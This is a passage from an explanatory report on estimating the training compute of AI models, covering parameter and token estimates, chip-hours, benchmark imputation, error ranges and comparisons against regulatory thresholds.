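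Comparing wrong answers can help with some of these cases, because models built from the same pretraining often make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave identical wrong answers to 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. The median for pairs of models from different companies was zero. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 matched on 89%, though from only nine questions. Anthropic describes Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, so the two should have the same number of parameters. Yet with reasoning on, Li's formula gives about 210 billion for Opus 4 and 850 billion for Opus 4.1. The higher figure is the better guide for both, since the lower one probably reflects refusals.

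Anyone repeating the test should turn off web search, because it lets a model find answers it hasn't stored. New questions are safer than Li's, which have been public since April 2026 and may have been in later models' training data.

### From total to active parameters

Memorisation gives the total parameter count, but 6ND needs the active count, which can differ widely between models of nearly the same total size. Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 24 times as much compute per token as training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, which has only 17 billion active parameters.

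The following table multiplies Li's estimate of 1.6 trillion total parameters for Opus 4.6 by the share of parameters that are active in each of several open models. The last column assumes 20 trillion training tokens, purely for illustration.

| Open model | Total parameters (billion) | Active parameters (billion) | Total per active | Active parameters at a total of 1.6 trillion (billion) | Training compute (FLOP) |
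|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B | 300 | 47 | 6 | 250 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4.7 | 355 | 32 | 11 | 144 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 18 | 88 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 | 17 | 23 | 69 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 3 | 27 | 60 | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | about 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 51 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ |

The compute estimate varies by a factor of 5 among the mixture-of-experts designs, and by a factor of 31 if Opus 4.6 could be dense. Depending on the design, the same total parameter count puts the model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or above the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws. Knowing the model's size doesn't narrow down the design much, since Qwen3-Next has one of the highest ratios in the table and by far the fewest parameters.

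The total is also uncertain, with Li's 90% interval for Opus 4.6 running from 503 billion to 5.1 trillion parameters. Applying Kimi K2's ratio to the lower end gives 16 billion active parameters, and applying ERNIE's to the upper end gives 800 billion. Training on 20 trillion tokens would then take between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 50-fold range that doesn't include uncertainty about the number of tokens.

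Recall can also be used to estimate active parameters directly, instead of total parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that, with the data from Li's first version, the median error was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters, not much worse than the 1.49 for totals. Most of the mixture-of-experts models in that comparison had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so even a poor predictor would seldom have been far wrong. The small error is therefore weak evidence that the method would be accurate for a closed model, which may lie outside that range.

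The estimator therefore needs separate evidence of the active share, such as a low input price or the time the service takes to process long prompts. Opus 4.6's generation speed suggests about 100 billion active parameters. Li's revised total is about 16 times that figure, a ratio close to DeepSeek-V3's. The original total of 5.3 trillion is about 53 times that figure, well above any ratio in the table. However, if generation speed depends mainly on total parameters, as Nesov argues, the match with DeepSeek-V3's ratio is not evidence about the active share.

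## Estimating an undisclosed number of training tokens

Generation speed, price and recall are evidence of a model's parameter count, but they provide almost no evidence about D, the number of tokens it trained on. Longer training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so the model runs at the same speed and costs the same to serve. Recall improves with more training text, but an outsider can't separate that effect from the effect of model size. DatologyAI's 8-billion-parameter model and Qwen3-8B would perform similarly in a speed test, although Qwen3-8B trained on 36 times as many tokens.

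When a developer hasn't published a model's token count, the best basis for an estimate is what it disclosed about an earlier model. The next best is the token counts of comparable open models, followed by the supply of text and the chips the developer had. If all of these fail, an estimator can infer the compute from test scores without estimating the parameter or token count.

### Earlier models from the same developer

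Developers usually extend their previous dataset when they train a new model, so the last disclosed figure is a good starting point, but it goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for V4-Pro and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash, so using V3's figure for V4-Pro would have given an estimate too low by a factor of 2.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) gives 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

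Other developers have made similar jumps, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open models. Alibaba used 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B in November 2023, 7 trillion for Qwen2 in June 2024, 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 that September and later 36 trillion for Qwen3. Meta went from 2 trillion for Llama 2 to 15 trillion for Llama 3 in nine months. Doubling the last disclosed figure for each new generation is therefore a reasonable first guess, but token counts can also fall. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on about 10 trillion tokens and its successor on about 8.5 trillion, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

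The last detailed disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too old to be much use. Thompson (2026), an analyst who maintains a table of more than 800 models, dates the decline in disclosure to around 2023, when Google DeepMind stopped publishing detailed training papers.

### Tokens per parameter

Many estimates multiply N by a typical number of tokens per parameter. The best-known value is 20, from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, who asked how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They found that the two should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens for each parameter. If D is 20N, then 6ND is 120N², and the best size for a compute budget C is:

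N ≈ √(C ÷ 120)

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. According to Thompson, earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had implied only 1.7 tokens per parameter.

Researchers still use 20 tokens per parameter as a reference ratio in small experiments, as *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) did for models of about 125 million and 400 million parameters. The ratio is a poor guide to commercial models because it minimises training compute and leaves out the compute needed for serving. For DeepSeek-V3's training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives a dense model of 166 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Serving each token with that model would take 4.5 times as much arithmetic as with V3, which has 37 billion active parameters.

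Serving a model soon takes more compute than training it. Training takes 6ND FLOP and serving takes 2N per token, so the two are equal once the model has processed 3D tokens for customers, or about 10 trillion in this example. DeepSeek's service was processing about 430 billion tokens a day in early 2025, excluding cached tokens, and would have reached 10 trillion in just over three weeks. Developers therefore train smaller models on far more text than the rule implies, which is called overtraining.

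Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. This is twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20, but Meta's own experiments put the best ratio for its compute budget at about 40, so it isn't a sign of overtraining. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter. Some of the excess over Chinchilla's ratio may not be overtraining either, because the experts that a given token doesn't use also need text to learn from. Dividing by V3's total parameters gives 22 tokens per parameter, so the model appears to follow Chinchilla's ratio. But multiplying its 37 billion active parameters by 20 would give an estimate of 740 billion tokens, a twentieth of the true number.

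The next table gives the ratios for some newer open models, using figures from the developers' reports. The reports include *Kimi K2* (2025), by Moonshot AI, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes an unrelated family of models.

| Model | Released | Active parameters (billion) | Pretraining tokens (trillion) | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 | 15.5 | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
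| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 | 33 | 673 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 33 | 8.2 | 248 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 | 45 | 2,810 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | November 2026 | 0.88 | 5.0 | 5,710 | 2.7 × 10²² |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters to process each prompt token and 16 billion to generate each output token. Training should need all 16 billion, because the model has to predict every token of the training text. An estimator who inferred N from the price of input tokens could therefore get half the correct value.

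The ratios in the table differ by a factor of 23, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 9. Developers tend to train every model in a family on much the same text, whatever its size. DeepSeek did so with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, and Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for both the 32-billion and the 72-billion version of Qwen2.5. Using a comparable model's token count is therefore usually safer than using its ratio.

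Applying DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400 to the V4 models gives 19.6 trillion tokens for V4-Pro, which is too low by a factor of 1.7, and 5.2 trillion for V4-Flash, which is too low by a factor of 6. Using V3's token count instead gives an estimate that is too low by a factor of 2.2 for both. A ratio also makes any error in N count twice, because the estimator multiplies by N to get D and again to get the compute.

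Extrapolating the trend in ratios is riskier still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models were trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. At that pace the ratio would now be about 1,800, and a model with 100 billion active parameters would have trained on 180 trillion tokens, four times the highest count in the table. Very small models also raise the ratio without using unusual amounts of text. For example, Thompson lists 80,000 tokens per parameter for LFM2.5-350M, which comes to 28 trillion tokens.

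A borrowed token count depends on the tokenizer and may not cover the whole training run, so both need checking. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens for its model, but the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it tested, because they fit less text into each token. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in later stages before post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so counting only the first stage would miss 29% of the tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the later stages added less than 3%.

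### The supply of text

The amount of text in the world sets a loose upper limit on D. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The stock is nearly seven times what DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, and developers can exceed it by adding images or synthetic text, or by repeating text.

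*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compared dense models of up to 1 billion parameters with mixture-of-experts models that used the same number of parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts models overfitted more to repeated data, learning the repeated passages too closely and doing worse on new text. The experiments were small, but they are a reason to doubt an estimate in which a large mixture-of-experts model trains on the same data many times.

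The size of a developer's dataset isn't enough to determine D, because the developer may train on only part of it. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2 but trained on 8.2 trillion, because it lacked the compute and time to use the rest. Of its 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, it used at most 3.9 trillion. The developers of Skywork-13B, an older Chinese model, also used about half of their 6-trillion-token dataset. Using either dataset's size as D would have roughly doubled the compute estimate.

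### Chips and training time

A developer's chips limit its training compute, and therefore the product of N and D. The estimator works out the most operations the chips could have performed, using the hardware formula with a generous utilisation, and divides by 6N:

maximum D = maximum compute ÷ 6N

A.X K2 is a useful test because SK Telecom published its hardware as well as its token count. Suppose it had kept the token count secret. An estimator might then have started with a range of 10 trillion tokens, as for A.X K1, to 45 trillion, as for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. SK Telecom pretrained the model on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, using 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

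512 × 70 × 86,400 × (4.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the full 8-bit peak, this would be enough to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on 70 trillion tokens. Large runs rarely reach half of that peak, so 35 trillion is a generous upper limit, which rules out the top of the range. The estimator could use the 17% of peak that DeepSeek achieved with V3, which gives a central estimate of 12 trillion.

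The true figure of 8.2 trillion is below the whole starting range and corresponds to 12% of the peak. The percentage is low partly because SK Telecom used full recomputation, which 6ND doesn't count. The ceiling was correct, but it was more than four times the true figure, which is too high for an estimate.

For the richest companies, the ceiling is often too high to rule out any plausible token count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of 209,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Half of that capacity, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, could have performed 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This estimate uses the H100's 8-bit peak, on which Epoch AI's unit is based, and using the 16-bit peak would halve it. If Claude Opus 4.6 has 100 billion active parameters, 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train it on more than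 1,000 trillion tokens, over three times the world's stock of high-quality text. By the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

McCandlish's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train gives a tighter limit. If it covers Opus 4.6, the model trained on fewer than 167 trillion tokens with 100 billion active parameters, or fewer than 42 trillion with 400 billion, because the limit on D is lower when N is larger.

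Chip-hours can also provide a check on a proposed token count. Thompson estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained on 30 trillion tokens, based on a tokens-per-parameter ratio adjusted for other evidence. With 5.1 billion active parameters, training would have taken 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 12% of what the reported 2.1 million H100 hours could have delivered at the 16-bit peak. That utilisation is low, but 30 trillion tokens is more plausible than the 75 to 125 trillion that a normal utilisation would imply.

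### Reading compute off test scores

When N and D are both too uncertain, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores, a procedure called imputation. It has five steps:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
3. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the unknown model's score.
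4. Leave out some of the scores and check that the estimates remain reasonable.
5. Combine the result with anything else known about the developer's resources.

Suppose the curve for one benchmark is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute. A model that scores 73% has an x of about 25.5, which corresponds to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Raising the score to 75% raises the estimate by only 13%. But going from 95% to 97% raises it by 84%, because the curve is nearly flat there. Benchmarks that the best models have almost solved are therefore of little use for estimating those models' compute.

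The larger problem is that models differ in how much performance they get from the same compute. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash, before post-training, is comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding. A curve that passed through V4-Pro would therefore put V4.1-Flash at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than double the 4.3 × 10²⁴ that 6ND gives. SK Telecom's A.X K2 beat A.X K1 by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, so imputation would suggest a large increase in compute. But both models have 33 billion active parameters and A.X K2 trained on about 15% fewer tokens, so it probably used less compute.

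Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Those models are now too old to serve as references for new releases. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot AI claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, which came out a year earlier (Kimi, 2026). If that is right, a curve fitted to models like K2 would overstate K3's compute by about the same factor.

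Imputation is also circular when used to measure how efficiently a developer trains. The method assumes that the unknown model gets a normal return on its compute, so the result can't show that the model is better than its compute would predict. If a laboratory matched V4-Pro's performance with a tenth of the compute, imputation would assign both models the same compute and hide the efficiency gain. Imputed figures would also make the relationship between scores and compute look stronger than it is, because each one lies close to the fitted curve by construction. Epoch AI says that analyses of that relationship should exclude them, and its database records the estimation method so that users can filter them out.

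Token counts can be circular in a similar way. Epoch AI's table of open models lists 29 trillion tokens for Mistral Large 2 but leaves the reported dataset size blank. Epoch AI apparently worked backwards from the table's compute estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, since dividing that estimate by 6N gives 29 trillion. Putting the token count into 6ND therefore returns the same estimate and provides no independent evidence for it.

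## Calculating the error range and what it allows one to conclude

An estimate of training compute should include a range as well as a central figure. For a model served only through an API, a reasonable result might be 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% interval from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁶. One can then conclude that the model probably exceeds the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether it took more compute than a competitor's model, unless the two estimates are far apart.

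### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI sorts its database entries into three classes, each with its own 90% interval.

| Class | True value lies within | Interval for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported the inputs, or the only guess is a utilisation of 30–50% |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | An important detail is ambiguous, such as MedBERT's number format |
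| Speculative | a factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | The main inputs are guesses within credible ranges, as with GPT-4 |

An entry can have a training compute, a parameter count and a dataset size, and its single label describes whichever is most uncertain. An open model with an exact parameter count but a guessed token count therefore gets the label that fits the token count.

The classes are also too coarse for some models. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels the figure speculative. If "speculative" means the same there as in the database, the interval extends to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is nine times the compute of Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The note beside the Claude Opus 4 entry gives a much narrower range, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but no probability for it.

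Other analysts' ranges may mean something different. When Thompson lists a model at 2 trillion parameters, Thompson means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion using a factor of 2 attributed to Epoch AI. That factor comes from Erdil's comment on a single estimate, and even the narrowest class in Epoch AI's database is wider than a factor of 2.

### Combining errors

Training compute is a product, so an error in any input multiplies the result. If N and D are each within a factor of 2, the compute is within a factor of 4 at worst. But that requires both errors to be at their limits and in the same direction. If the errors are independent, their logarithms add as squares:

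ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the factors for the inputs and F is the factor for the result. If both input factors are 2, the square root is √(0.48 + 0.48) = 0.98, so F is e^0.98, or about 2.7. The formula works if all the factors describe 90% intervals and the errors in the logarithms roughly follow a bell curve.

Most of the error in the compute estimate comes from the least certain input. If N is within a factor of 4 and D within a factor of 1.5, the compute is within a factor of 4.2. Learning D exactly would only reduce that to 4, so someone with limited time should work on improving the estimate of N.

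### An API-only model from start to finish

As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst infers from a model's generation speed that it has 100 billion active parameters, and estimates from comparable open models that it was trained on 30 trillion tokens. Suppose also that each estimate could be off by a factor of 2.

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With the combined factor of 2.7, the 90% interval is 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁵.

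Post-training compute adds to pretraining compute, so the estimator first has to turn it into a multiplier. If post-training took between 10% and 100% as much compute as pretraining, the multiplier is between 1.1 and 2.0. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is √(1.1 × 2.0) = 1.48, and both ends are within a factor of 1.35 of it. Including this multiplier raises the central estimate to 2.7 × 10²⁵, but only increases the combined factor from 2.7 to 2.8. Leaving out post-training would therefore have made the estimate too low but barely narrowed the range.

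The number format has a larger effect on the width of the error range. The figure of 100 billion parameters assumes 8 bits per parameter, and the same speed would imply 50 billion at 16 bits or 200 billion at 4 bits. If the estimator gives 8 bits a probability of one half and the other two formats a quarter each, the factor rises to 3.7.

Speculative decoding could also double or halve the inferred parameter count. Treating that as another factor of 2 raises the total to 4.4.

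| Sources of error included | Central estimate (FLOP) | Factor | 90% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Also post-training | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 | 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 7.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Also the number format | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Also speculative decoding | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.4 | 6.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

### Errors the formula misses

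The calculation treats the errors as independent, but often they are not. If the estimator had calculated D by multiplying N by a typical number of tokens per parameter, with N and the ratio each within a factor of 2, the compute would be within a factor of 4.7 instead of 2.7, before counting any other errors. Dependence can also narrow the error range. If the estimator knows the chips and the training time, the product of N and D is fairly certain, and an overestimate of N comes with an underestimate of D.

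Selective disclosure is harder to handle because it shifts the estimate in one direction. Most token counts come from developers of open models, whose habits may differ from those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and collecting more such counts wouldn't remove the bias. Developers also choose when to disclose information. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models during a debate about legal thresholds, where the claim supported the lower threshold that Anthropic favours. The claim may well be accurate, but outsiders would probably not have been told if they had been underestimating the compute instead. If it is accurate, different outsiders' estimates for Claude models tend to be wrong in the same direction.

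A published interval can also be too narrow because it leaves out errors in the method. The first version of Li's recall test gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 90% interval of 1.8 to 15.6 trillion parameters, according to a table that Thompson reproduces. After changing the scoring and removing flawed questions, Li put the model at 1.6 trillion, below that interval. The revised estimates for Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.7 also fell below their original intervals. Li also warns that estimates above about 1 trillion parameters depend on only two reference models and are less certain than the standard interval indicates.

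### When agreement confirms an estimate

If two independent estimates are each within a factor of 3, their average on a logarithmic scale is within a factor of 2.2. If the estimates instead depend on the same uncertain input, their average is no better than either one.

Many repeated figures have a common origin. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, describes a much-quoted list that gives GPT-4o about 200 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini about 8 billion, with a note that the sizes are estimates from public articles. R-bloggers' *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (2025) traced a similar claim about GPT-4o mini, in a medical preprint, to an offhand comment that OpenAI's marketing team allegedly emailed to a journalist. A reader who found both the list and the preprint might count two sources for the 8 billion figure when that comment may be the only one.

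Careful estimates can share inputs too. In its entry for Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI judges that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably similar to GPT-4 and that Opus 4 was almost certainly larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An error in the GPT-4 figure, which is speculative, could therefore affect the estimates for all three models. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours and cost $490 million. Epoch AI derived the hours from details of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI scaled it up. The cost works out to $2 an hour, so it doesn't separately check the hours.

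Nikolić faced the same problem within a single method. A model that has seen one book unusually often will do well on fragments of every length from that book, so counting each length as separate evidence would exaggerate the certainty. Nikolić's statistical test therefore groups the results by book. Someone estimating training compute can likewise count all the figures that depend on one rumour or assumption as a single piece of evidence.

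Agreement between estimates is more convincing when the methods can fail for different reasons. Opus 4.6's generation speed implies 1.1 to 1.8 trillion total parameters, if speed depends on the total. Li's revised recall test gives 1.6 trillion. Batch sizes and chips affect only the speed estimate, and refusals affect only the recall test. The agreement therefore supports a total of that order, but not any particular number of active parameters.

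Whether the estimators knew each other's results also matters. Li's first version estimated that Opus 4.6 had 5.3 trillion parameters, which Thompson counts as a match with Thompson's own estimate of about 5 trillion. Thompson gives an estimate a higher confidence grade when more independent signals agree. Li later revised the figure to 1.6 trillion, which removed the match, so the earlier agreement was a poor reason for a higher grade.

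### How earlier estimates fared

A few developers have disclosed a closed model's size after outsiders had estimated it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the 3 trillion of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Thompson had estimated the same figure for both earlier models.

Thompson's figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4 count as one success, because Thompson based the Grok 4 figure on xAI's statements that the model was an upgrade of Grok 3 without new pretraining. Thompson also chose the example and lists no misses, so readers can't tell from it how often the estimates are right. Musk's figure is a round number from a talk, and outsiders could confirm it only from the weights.

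Li's revised test gives 2.1 trillion parameters for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. Both estimates are about two thirds of the size Musk disclosed, which is well inside the 90% intervals. Li published after the disclosure, but neither model was among the references used to fit the line. The result is respectable, although the two models again provide little more than one test of the method.

Grok 2 is better documented because xAI released its weights, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported. In a forum discussion that followed, *What do we know about the architecture so far?*, one user estimated about 260 billion total parameters and 30 billion active. In *Parameter Scale of Grok-2*, another user, kimjohn, counted 270 billion total and 115 billion active from the architecture. The total was easy to guess from the size of the files, but the first user's active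 count was too low by a factor of almost 4. A compute estimate that used this count in 6ND would have been too low by the same factor.

Using the ratio of total to active parameters from other mixture-of-experts models would have been no more accurate. Those in the earlier table have between 6 and 31 total parameters for each active one, which would give Grok 2 between 9 and 42 billion active parameters. Its true ratio is 2.3. Even if the recall test had estimated total parameters perfectly, applying a ratio from the table would have understated the compute by a factor of between 2.7 and 13.

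Guessing size from performance can also lead to underestimates, because a model that performs poorly for its size looks smaller than it is. Grok 1 turned out to have 314 billion parameters, a quarter of them active, and one reader of *xAI releases Grok base model* called it "much larger than I expected for its performance", though a single comment is weak evidence.

All of these check parameter counts. Disclosures that could be used to check an estimate of training compute are rarer, and McCandlish's gives only an upper limit.

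### Comparing two laboratories

The same formula gives the error in the ratio of two estimates. If each is within a factor of 3:

√((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) = 1.55, and e^1.55 ≈ 4.7

Suppose the best estimates are 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for one laboratory's model and 10²⁵ FLOP for another's. The first model appears to have used four times as much compute, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.85 to 19, so the two may have used the same amount.

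A comparison between an API-only model and an open one is usually less certain. If the closed model took an estimated 10²⁶ FLOP, within a factor of 10, and the open one 10²⁵, within a factor of 3, their estimated ratio of 10 is uncertain by a factor of 13, so the open model may have taken slightly more compute.

Some differences in compute are large enough to show which model used more, despite the error in the estimates. By the 6ND count, Llama 3.1 405B took 11.5 times as much pretraining compute as DeepSeek-V3. Even if each estimate is only good to a factor of 3, Llama's compute was at least 2.4 times V3's. The uncertainty is smaller than that here because Meta and DeepSeek published their parameter and token counts, provided that both reported them honestly.

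Shared errors make agreement between estimates less convincing, but they make the ratio between two models more certain. If someone estimates the sizes of two models from their speeds on the same host and misjudges the host's memory bandwidth, both sizes are wrong by the same factor and the ratio is unaffected. If each size is uncertain by a factor of 3 and half of the squared error is shared, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 3, compared with 4.7 if the errors were independent. This helps most when the same developer made both models, because different companies may use different chips and number formats.

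### A rival that seems too good for its compute

Methods improve, so a competitor's model can match a leader's results with less compute. Such a match isn't enough to support the claim, sometimes made about competitors, that a model is too good for its reported compute and its developer is hiding something. In the price data of Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms lower prices by a factor of about 3 a year.

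The following table assumes that a rival's newer methods would normally let it match the leader with a third of the compute, and that this factor of 3 is uncertain by a factor of 2.

| Error in the two estimates | Gap needed to show that the rival used less compute | Gap that ordinary progress would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of 3 and 3 | 4.7 | 16 |
| Factors of 3 and 10 | 13 | 42 |
| Factors of 10 and 10 | 26 | 84 |
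| Factors of 3 and 31 | 37 | 118 |

If both estimates are good, a rival that appears to have used a tenth of the leader's compute probably did use less than the leader, but a gap of that size is not suspicious. If the leader's model is available only through an API, even a 30-fold gap may be unremarkable.

These thresholds are still too low for someone who went looking for a surprising case. When two laboratories used equal compute, each gap in the middle column has a 5% chance of appearing in a given direction. Among ten separate pairs of such laboratories, the chance of finding at least one such gap is about 40%. The performance of the two models is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 update to its capabilities index that gives better-justified error ranges and lets users compare models directly, so they can check whether two models perform equally well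 before asking why.

The rival also supplies much of the evidence. If it releases the weights, outsiders can count the parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its files take up 1.56 terabytes. But if a developer reports half the true number of training tokens, the 6ND estimate is halved too, and outsiders can't detect the error from the files. They also have to rely on the developer's account of the chip-hours, the synthetic data and any use of another company's model as a teacher.

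A rival that sells only API access controls even more, since it also chooses the speed, the price and how readily the model refuses obscure questions. Nikolić explicitly assumes that the developer isn't trying to hide or distort the signal. That is reasonable for most companies, which set speeds and prices for more important reasons, but less so for one already suspected of concealing its compute.

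Even an unusually large gap would not show which explanation is right. Suppose most laboratories need 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a rival reaches it and reports 10²⁵. It may have done so with 10²⁵ FLOP and methods ten times as efficient, with 10²⁶ and ordinary methods, or with 3 × 10²⁵ and methods about three times as efficient. Estimating the compute from benchmark scores would not help, because that procedure assumes ordinary efficiency. Alternatively, the reported compute may be accurate, with some of the model's ability distilled from a teacher model that another company trained.

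Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that doesn't depend on the score or the developer's word. If the developer publishes its methods and other laboratories get the same gain from them, better methods are the likely explanation. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could infer chip-hours from the energy used in training, or ask the cloud companies that rented out the chips. Cloud records give only an upper limit on a training run's chip-hours, because customers also use their chips for other work. A determined developer could also split the run between several cloud companies.

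### A model near a legal threshold

Comparing an estimate with a threshold involves only one uncertain number, so the margin can be smaller. For 95% confidence that a model's training compute is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate has to exceed the threshold by its error factor.

| Error in the estimate | Below 10²⁵ with 95% confidence if the estimate is under | Above 10²⁵ with 95% confidence if the estimate is over |
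|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Factor of 10 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

Between the two limits, an estimator can still give a probability. The number of standard deviations between the estimate and the threshold is:

z = 1.645 × ln(estimate ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(error factor)

A table of the normal distribution converts z to a probability. The API-only model above has an estimate of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a factor of 4.4, so z is 1.1 and the probability that its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is about 86%. The same calculation gives about 7% for the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws.

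Real entries in Epoch AI's list are often this close to a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on its parameter count and dataset size. If that is right to within a factor of 3, the model has about a 91% chance of being above the European threshold of 10²⁵. For another model, Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, and the lower end would fall below the threshold if the estimate were just 10% too high. The written range for Claude Opus 4 is entirely above 10²⁵ but includes 10²⁶.

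A probability of 86% is a good reason for a regulator to ask questions, but it doesn't show that a developer broke the rules. The developer has the logs and must report a figure accurate to within 30%, and the legal total may include compute used to generate synthetic data unknown to outsiders. Erben and colleagues see a more modest use for performance-based estimates, as spot checks on models reported as clearly below the threshold. If a developer reports 10²⁴ FLOP and the estimate is 10²⁶, even a 31-fold error would not explain the hundredfold difference.

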